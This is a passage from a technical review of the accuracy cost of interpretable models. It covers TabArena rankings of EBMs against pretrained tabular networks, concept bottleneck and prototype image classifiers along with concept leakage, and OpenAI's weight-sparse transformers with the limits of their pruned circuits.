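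Studies should report an interval for the accuracy gap, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was small. In the example with 1,000 shared cases, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, which is compatible with no loss of accuracy and also with two extra mistakes per hundred patients. Reporting only the lack of significance would make the tradeoff look absent, while reporting only which model came first would make it look decisive.

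Random test rows also come from the same period and institutions as the training rows, while the cases a deployed model meets may not. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with fraud in *Beyond IID*. An analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them, but one who wants to block new fraud has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would overrate models that exploit information from the future. *Beyond IID* also reports that, on two datasets whose rows form natural groups, the model rankings from random splits had an agreement of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the correct ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

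Learning the asthma pattern would likewise have improved a model's score on a random test set from the pneumonia records. The problem could have shown up as a loss of accuracy only in data from patients who had not received the same intensive treatment.

### Two large comparisons

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They ran models 68,500 times in total, searching extensively for good settings and using cross-validation, which rotates the rows used for testing. They also examined the additive models' plots to judge how readable they are. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

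The study set out to challenge the belief that only opaque models can be highly accurate, and it is good evidence against that belief. But its conclusion rejects only a "strict" tradeoff, which still allows for a small average gap in accuracy, or a large one on some datasets. It also applies to the models available at the time, before the pretrained networks that now lead the field.

Billa and colleagues used far more data, with 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, counting any method in both groups twice. They tried up to 50 settings for each method per search.

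In regression, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came next, along with IGANN and polynomial regression. The difference in raw scores between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods were hard to rank. The researchers also tried to predict which method would win from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how linear it was. This worked reasonably well for regression but failed for classification, so an analyst with a yes-or-no outcome has little choice but to try several methods.

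To test the models on shifted data, they changed the distribution of outcomes. For classification, they altered the proportion of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. For regression, they removed one quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best regression methods, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking.

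The study compares only interpretable methods, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one over a black-box model. It does identify good candidates for the interpretable side of that comparison, and it shows how much computing time some of them need. The optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times longer to train than ordinary trees and were slightly less accurate, but they were much smaller and easier to read.

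### TabArena and the pretrained networks

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful current source for measuring how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. It is a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep adding to, started because flaws in older benchmarks went uncorrected after publication and because those benchmarks compared new models with outdated ones. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from 14 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They excluded the others for reasons that included duplication, quality or licence problems, too little data, and not representing a real prediction task on a table.

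The design meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Erickson and colleagues tested each tunable model with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, and the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search. The researchers evaluated every model on the same splits, using three-fold cross-validation repeated ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. They calculated the leaderboard's 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the results. But they chose only datasets for which a random split is appropriate, so TabArena contains no test on shifted data.

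Pretrained tabular networks, also called tabular foundation models, now lead this leaderboard. Their developers generate a huge number of artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and picks some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the outcome. The tabular network trains on these tables and learns to predict missing outcomes in tables it has never seen. To use it on real data, an analyst gives it the whole training table, including outcomes, and the new rows. It then predicts the missing outcomes without any change to its weights.

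These networks are fully opaque. TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters (*TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). Each prediction also depends on the table that the analyst supplied with the new row, so an investigator needs that exact table as well as the weights to reproduce it. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *TabAbax* that mislabelled rows in the table can silently make the predictions worse.

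TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model "wins" against another on a dataset if its error is lower, and the ratings are fitted to all these pairwise results. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, lists the EBM at 1272, LightGBM at 1433 and TabPFN-3, then the best single model, at 1673. LightGBM's 161-point lead means it should beat the EBM about 72% of the time, and TabPFN-3's 401-point lead means it should beat the EBM about 91% of the time.

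By October the leaderboard had grown to 99 entries, counting different settings of the same model separately. Cheng and colleagues reprint it in full. In the table below, "improvability" is the average percentage by which the best entry's error on each dataset is lower than the model's. The EBM, LightGBM and linear entries are the tuned and ensembled versions, which combine models with different settings.

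| Model | Elo, October 2026 | Expected win rate against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | 1948 | 98% | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 1626 | 89% | 11.7% |
| LightGBM | 1411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 19% | 28.0% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

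Pretrained networks hold all of the top ten places. The EBM's rating fell by 18 points between June and October, although nothing suggests the EBM itself got worse. Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool, and *Thinking in Depth* (2026) cautions against comparing ratings from different pools. Measured within each snapshot, the gap between the EBM and LightGBM barely changed, from 161 points to 156, while the gap between the EBM and the best single model grew from 401 to 703.

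The same leaderboard shows how much the result depends on tuning:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1192 | 1220 | 1254 |
| LightGBM | 1184 | 1368 | 1411 |

With default settings, LightGBM and the EBM are practically tied. Tuning adds 184 points to LightGBM's rating but only 29 to the EBM's. Comparing both models at their defaults would therefore show no loss of accuracy from using the interpretable EBM, and tuning only the EBM would put it ahead of LightGBM.

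Purucker and colleagues disclose that several of TabArena's maintainers also develop models evaluated on it, including some in the TabPFN family. The code and results are public, so others can more easily check for favouritism.

### What a win rate leaves out

Codesota describes the "price of full interpretability" as roughly 160 Elo points against LightGBM. But an Elo gap measures how often one model beats another, not by how much. Suppose model A's AUC is 0.001 higher than model B's on nine datasets and 0.1 lower on a tenth. A wins 90% of the time, yet B has the higher average AUC. A hospital whose patients resemble those in the tenth dataset would be much better off with B.

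Erickson and colleagues chose Elo knowing that it ignores the size of the differences between models. Because every dataset counts equally, a few datasets with unusually large differences cannot dominate the ranking. They added improvability for readers who care about the size of the differences, and it can be used to estimate roughly how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

On the 38 classification datasets, improvability is 22.1% for the EBM, 19.3% for LightGBM and 4.1% for LimiX-2, which leads that part of the leaderboard. This makes the EBM's error about 3.5% larger than LightGBM's and 23% larger than LimiX-2's. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures accuracy by AUC, so the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.900 on some task, LightGBM would have about 0.903 and LimiX-2 about 0.919 at these ratios. This calculation applies averages to one hypothetical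 dataset, and datasets with more than two classes use a different measure, so it gives only the order of magnitude of the differences in AUC.

The loss of accuracy is clearer in regression. On those 13 datasets, LightGBM should beat the EBM 89% of the time, compared with 66% in classification. The EBM's error is about 7% larger than LightGBM's and 19% larger than that of Kumo-Tabular, the leading model. These figures are uncertain because there are so few datasets, and the lower end of the interval for the EBM's regression rating is 190 points below the estimate. Still, Billa and colleagues also found that the choice of model matters more in regression than in classification. They suggest that the groups in classification overlap, so results depend on details such as where a model draws the boundary between them.

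Whether such a gap matters depends on how the model is used. A rise in AUC from 0.900 to 0.903 will rarely justify a model that nobody can understand. A rise to 0.919 might, if the model is used to choose which of many thousands of patients get a scarce treatment and the gain persists outside the benchmark.

### Is an ensemble of EBMs still interpretable?

The EBM gets its best rating as an ensemble that averages the predictions of several EBMs with different settings. Even the entry with default settings averages eight models, each trained with a different eighth of the training data held out. If people cannot follow the average, TabArena overstates how well an interpretable model does.

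In regression, averaging preserves the additive form. Each EBM is a sum of curves, and the average of several sums is the sum of the averaged curves. An analyst can therefore merge the ensemble into one EBM that makes identical predictions. The only complication is that the members may have selected different pairs of inputs, and the merged model must include all of them. The list of terms may become too long to take in at once, though each term keeps its meaning. In Lipton's terms, the merged model remains decomposable but becomes less simulatable.

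Classification is more complicated, because averaging probabilities differs from averaging log-odds. Suppose two models each use a different yes-or-no input, and each gives log-odds of −4 (a risk of 1.8%) for "no" and 0 (50%) for "yes". When both inputs are "no", the average risk is 1.8%. Changing one to "yes" raises the average to 26%, which adds 2.95 to the log-odds. Changing the other as well raises it to 50%, which adds only 1.05. In the averaged model, each input's effect on the log-odds therefore depends on the other input, although neither original model contains a pair term.

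The members of a real ensemble are usually much more alike than these two, so the distortion should be smaller. An analyst can avoid it by averaging the log-odds, which gives an ordinary EBM. That model's predictions would differ slightly from those TabArena scored, so someone would have to test it separately.

Excluding the ensembled EBM changes the measured performance gap only slightly. Ensembling raises the EBM's rating from 1220 to 1254, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55% against the tuned version. If a strict reader accepted only the tuned version, LightGBM's expected win rate against the EBM would rise from 71% to 75%.

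### Whether the 2026 standings overturn the earlier finding

Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion still holds as they worded it. An EBM remains close in accuracy to LightGBM, a standard opaque model, and far ahead of a linear model. But on average, choosing an interpretable model for tabular data now means losing some accuracy, contrary to the stronger claim that people often draw from such studies. The loss is measured against the best opaque model, which has improved quickly while the EBM has not.

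This does not show that the new gap comes from interpretability. LightGBM and the EBM both add up small trees and learn only from the dataset they are given. The main difference is that LightGBM can combine many inputs at once. The gap between them, around 3.5% of the error in classification and 7% in regression, is therefore a reasonable estimate of the accuracy lost by restricting a model to single inputs and pairs. The estimate is imperfect because the two programs also differ in other ways, such as how much they gain from tuning.

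The pretrained networks also benefit from what they learned from artificial tables before they saw the real one. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the design of an existing network and changing only the artificial tables. In regression, better tables alone raised the network's rating by 228 points. In classification they added only 12, and a change to the network's design added another 64. At least for regression, much of the recent progress comes from better preparation for learning from limited data. In principle, an interpretable model could benefit from this too. For example, a pretrained network might produce the curves of an additive model instead of predictions. If that worked well, part of today's accuracy gap would be an artefact of current methods. Some of the gap would probably remain, because the additive model still couldn't represent effects that depend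 on three or more inputs at once, as in parity.

TabArena's datasets are also fixed, so its results exclude any accuracy gained by inspecting a model and then correcting the data, as in Rudin's electrical-grid project. Benchmarks like this may therefore overstate how much accuracy a team would lose by using an interpretable model if it has time to study its data.

The evidence is weakest for data from new places and later periods, where deployed systems most need it. Purucker and colleagues built the BeyondArena benchmark to address this, and many of its 142 datasets require predictions for unseen groups or later dates. In June 2026, they found that pretrained networks did well on tables with up to 100,000 training rows but did worse than tuned conventional models on larger tables and on data from new groups. Newer networks have narrowed that gap. In September, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5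 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks remained ahead on grouped, later-dated and large data.

None of BeyondArena's 41 entries as of October is an EBM, and its only additive models are linear. A hospital therefore cannot look up how much accuracy it would give up by using an EBM on patients from a new region. To find out, it would have to hold out whole hospitals from its own records and test both kinds of model on them.

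## Building interpretable image classifiers

A pixel, unlike a table column, has no meaning of its own, so an image classifier must first learn features that people can then try to interpret. So far, deep networks learn the best features. Designers of interpretable image classifiers therefore usually keep an opaque network for this first step and restrict what it passes on. They have the network score named concepts, compare image parts with stored examples, or show the network only one small patch at a time. A person can then follow the final step, but the explanation is faithful only if the numbers entering that step represent what their labels suggest.

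### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings". The second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training image needs a label and a set of concept annotations. Joint training adds two losses:

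total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The label loss penalises wrong labels, and the concept loss penalises scores that differ from the annotations. When λ is close to zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network whose middle layer need not match the concepts. A larger λ keeps the scores closer to the annotations. Designers can also train the parts independently, fitting f to the true annotations, so that the label never influences the concept scores.

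Koh and colleagues tested this on CUB, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. Their opaque network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly, the joint bottleneck 80.1% and the independent one 76.0%. On knee X-rays, the joint bottleneck graded arthritis slightly better than the opaque network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists assign this grade using the same ten concepts as the bottleneck, such as bone spurs, so the list probably leaves out little that affects the grade.

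The accuracy gap has since narrowed, at least on some datasets. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects its concepts from features that a separate program finds in an opaque network, so nobody has to annotate images. It matched that network's accuracy on most of six datasets, beating it on one, and came within two points on two others. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still describes a systematic gap between concept bottlenecks and opaque classifiers built on the same image features.

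### Comparing parts with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. A network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with a few hundred numbers.
2. The model holds ten prototypes per species. Each is the description of one patch from a training photograph, so a person can look at it.
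3. For each prototype, the model finds the patch with the closest description and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The score is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one.
4. The model multiplies the similarity scores by fixed weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored prototypes. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head received a similarity score of 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. Its accuracy on CUB, a dataset of bird images, ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes to 2.9 points above it. Adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets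 together raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the six baselines were single networks.

*Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.7% accuracy on CUB for a newer prototype network built on DenseNet-161. Chen and colleagues had measured 80.1% with prototypes and 82.2% without on the same base network. *Diverse by Design* also shows a case where ProtoPNet used five prototypes on background. Accuracy is a poor guide to prototype quality. In an experiment reported in *OPAL* (2026), removing two constraints from a prototype model barely changed its accuracy but made the prototypes much less consistent in which part of the bird they matched.

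Another problem is that a patch's description can contain information from outside the patch. In vision transformers, now a common type of image network, every patch can draw on every other. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested how much part-based classifiers depend on this outside information by running the network on each explained region alone. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 points for the two least affected models, 40 for ProtoPNet and 82 for the most affected. Retraining under the restriction recovered only some of the loss. In another test, a part was painted over with the image's average colour, and existing models still gave it 75–95% of its original evidence. An investigator who read that the woodpecker's head had decided the prediction could therefore be looking at the wrong part of the picture.

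### Adding up evidence from small patches

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) presented in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, processes one small square patch of the image at a time and outputs evidence for each possible label. It then averages the evidence over all patches and picks the label with the highest average. This makes it in effect an additive model whose inputs are patches, so anyone can read exactly how much each patch contributed.

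Because BagNet is an additive model, it ignores how distant patches relate to each other. A photograph of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. It still did well on ImageNet, a standard collection of images with 1,000 labels. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the correct label 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary deep network. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%. The gap between BagNet and the best opaque networks was larger, because some were already more accurate than VGG-16.

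The patches also showed what the model had learned. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs were holding up their catch. An investigator could spot this the way Caruana's team spotted the asthma rule. But the network that scores each patch is still opaque, so an investigator can see where the evidence came from but has to work out what in the patch mattered.

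Tomczyk and colleagues combine patches with prototypes in a classifier called IsoPartFormer. It divides the object into six parts, describes each from its own pixels, and compares these descriptions with prototypes for each label. It then adds terms for the 15 pairs of parts, much as an EBM adds pair terms to its curves. Across 11 image collections, its average accuracy exceeded that of earlier part-based models, even those that could use information from the whole image. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that their guarantee requires no sacrifice of accuracy, but they compared IsoPartFormer with other interpretable models, not with the best opaque one. Their main version also uses a very large pretrained network, which may explain part of its lead.

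### Concept leakage

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem, called concept leakage, in which the score for a concept also encodes information about something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it predict "male".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept scores are trained without the label. They trained a bottleneck model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were then always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Scores of 0.02 and 0.10 both mean "not a 4", but the difference between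 them reflects how much the digit resembles a 4, and the second part of the model can use that difference to predict the label.

In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck included only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 by passing information about the third concept through the scores for the other two, so an explanation that listed only the two named concepts would have been wrong. Barbiero and colleagues' limit on accuracy still holds because it applies to the information in the scores, which can contain more information than the concepts they are named after.

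In many recent concept bottleneck models, the step from image features to concept scores and the step from concept scores to labels are both linear. If z is the vector of image features, the model computes W₂(W₁z), which equals (W₂W₁)z, a single linear classifier that can work equally well whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues found that such models scored above 85% on a 100-label version of ImageNet even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters. A non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores prevents this shortcut.

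In bird classification, leakage may account for much of the accuracy that concept bottleneck models appear to keep. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best identified only 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models score above 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The usual training labels also make leakage easy. They give every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, including body parts the photograph does not show, so a model can get every concept "right" by recognising the species and outputting that species' list.

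To find where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could use:

| Region available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell close to the level the annotations support. Training those patch scores on the species label as well raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%. Changing the patch size also changed the network in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of leakage exactly. Still, the results suggest that a model confined to its named concepts would lose much more accuracy on these photographs than the 2.4 points separating Koh and colleagues' joint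 bottleneck from their opaque network.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3% and used the named concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent bottleneck. This is a good reason to use such a model when accuracy matters most. But an investigator would have only a partial explanation, and if the unnamed values caused a failure, the concept scores would not show how.

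Tests for leakage can mislead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model with concept labels shuffled between images, so that they carry no information about the image or its label. High accuracy after shuffling indicates leakage. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, while a common design that needs no concept annotations leaked strongly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using two numerical measures of leakage. The design that scored near zero did so because it predicts the label directly from the image, without using its concepts.

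### Correcting one concept

A bottleneck lets an investigator change a concept score and see what happens to the label. Suppose a model wrongly reported severe arthritis in a knee X-ray, and a radiologist finds that the "bone spur" it detected is a flaw in the image. In this invented example, the second part of the model computes:

log-odds of severe arthritis = −2 + 2 × (narrowed joint) + 3 × (bone spur)

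The model scored the narrowed joint at 0.2 and the bone spur at 0.9, which gave log-odds of 1.1 for severe arthritis, or a probability of 75%. When the investigator sets the bone spur score to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged, the log-odds fall to −1.6 and the probability to 17%. Without the bone spur it wrongly detected, the model would not have reported severe arthritis. This test only explains the model's calculation, and does not show that removing a real bone spur would cure arthritis.

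Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on their X-rays. Replacing two concept scores with the true values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with a very small λ, however, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Leakage can undermine the test in the same way. If the bone-spur score also reflected general wear in the joint, setting it to 0 would erase that information too, and the investigator would attribute the whole change in the prediction to the false spur. Information about the label can also bypass the concept scores. Correcting a score may then leave the prediction unchanged, even though the misread part of the image affected it.

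Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the body part a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. An investigator should also alter the image and check that the concept score changes.

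Espinosa Zarlenga showed that models with a lot of leakage still respond well to corrections if training penalizes wrong labels after every concept has been set to its true value.

### Are more capable vision models harder to understand?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) measured how well people understand the features inside six opaque vision models, all vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. The researchers used a separate program to split each model's activations into thousands of features, then chose those that mattered most to that model's predictions on a shared set of images.

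Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one protocol, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with each other. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

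| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of matching size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating them. The best predictor of a model's scores was how tightly its features' activity was concentrated in one region of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such local features, was one of the most capable models and one of the more interpretable foundation models.

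Across six models, interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance at classifying images, outlining objects or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that the interpretability gap "is not a capability tradeoff", but six models are too few to establish this. A correlation across six models has to be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant. The six correlations for classifying and outlining were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, as expected if there were a tradeoff. These correlations are not independent evidence, because they come from the same six models, but a real tradeoff remains quite possible.

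Even a correlation of exactly zero across many models would not show that models can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. These models also differ in their training data and methods, and better data could mask a loss of accuracy caused by making features more readable. The study measured whether people can recognise individual features, but nobody can follow the whole computation of any of the six models, including ViT-B. It therefore cannot compare the accuracy of an interpretable model with that of an opaque one.

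To test directly whether requiring local features reduces capability, researchers could train the same network on the same images with and without that requirement. Colin and colleagues say that this direct check is still needed. Saralajew and colleagues' experiment on birds comes closest. Restricting each score to a 33-pixel patch made its evidence traceable but lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%.

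## Building interpretable language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each token in its vocabulary for how well it fits a gap in the text, usually the next position. As with image models, the most accurate language models compute these scores in ways nobody can follow. Two recent projects tried to change this by constraining different parts of the computation. OpenAI forced nearly all the weights in some small models to zero so that a person can trace individual connections from input to output. The company Guide Labs left most of a far larger model opaque but made its last step a sum over concepts, many of them named.

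### Setting most weights to zero

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Each place in a list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and the layers between them consist of neurons that work on one token at a time. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of channels and usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, possibly because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

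In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons while training transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at the start and reduced the number over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the aim as a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each.

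To check whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it must determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

For each task, Gao and colleagues then pruned the model to a circuit, a small part of the network that can carry out the task alone. The pruning program gives every node an on-off switch. The nodes are the neurons, the attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes a channel. The program adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. The usual target was a log loss of 0.15, at which the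 model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. They measured interpretability by counting the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes and averaging over the tasks, so a smaller circuit counts as more interpretable.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the code so far is print("hello, and the model has to choose the closing quote:

1. At the token that opens the string, a neuron in the first layer becomes positive. It does so for single and double quotes alike, so it detects quotes.
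2. Another neuron in the same layer becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head compares a "query" number from the latest token with a "key" number from each earlier token, and copies a "value" number mainly from the tokens that match best. The quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The head therefore copies the type from the opening quote and ignores "hello".
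4. The copied number raises the score of the closing double quote if it is positive, and of the closing single quote if it is negative.

This circuit still performed the task almost perfectly with every other node fixed at its average. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. But the circuit does not explain everything its parts do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

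Understanding a circuit can also show when the model will fail. Gao and colleagues found that the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both. If the nested list runs to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model treats the list as flat.

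Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and then observed this failure in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. An investigator who found this circuit after one failure could therefore predict which other inputs would cause the same kind of failure.

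### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning the same average error at predicting text like their training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. This comparison holds accuracy fixed, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

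Sparse models are less efficient than dense ones partly because of hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On one common chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss. But even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring between arbitrary pairs of numbers, so Gao and colleagues expect dense models to remain more efficient. They write that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

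For a team with a fixed computing budget, this inefficiency becomes a loss of accuracy. In the experiments, setting more weights to zero at a fixed model size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Longer training improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, because the connections can be spread across more neurons, with fewer for each. Increasing the model's size can therefore reduce the tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

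With present methods, a readable language model takes far more compute to train and run than a dense one, but this does not prove that it must be less accurate. Gao and colleagues also mention the more pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, though their 20 tasks are too easy to test this.

One way to avoid the extra computation is to leave the deployed model dense and train a sparse model to imitate its internal activations, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. When they changed the quote type recorded in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment that tested whether a line of code should end in a colon had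 a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, and an investigator would have to check that it is faithful.

### Whether the full model uses the pruned circuit

In February 2026 another researcher repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

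The researcher then pruned a model on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for this. Pruning still found one that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. There are so many combinations of nodes to switch off that a search can find one that produces behaviour the full model never shows. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence of how the full model works.

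Comparing the same parts before and after pruning revealed more problems:

- One node responded to women's names in the pruned model but to men's names in the full model.
- Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- In the full model, an attention head picked out the name in the sentence. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, and the circuit worked only because its remaining value nodes were almost inactive everywhere except at names.

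Pruned circuits can also fail on inputs that the full model handles. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model must continue with "him" or "her" to match the first person. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could pass by always choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. One full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Pruning this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, produced 77 circuits that reached the target accuracy, but many of them failed completely on the same-gender sentences.

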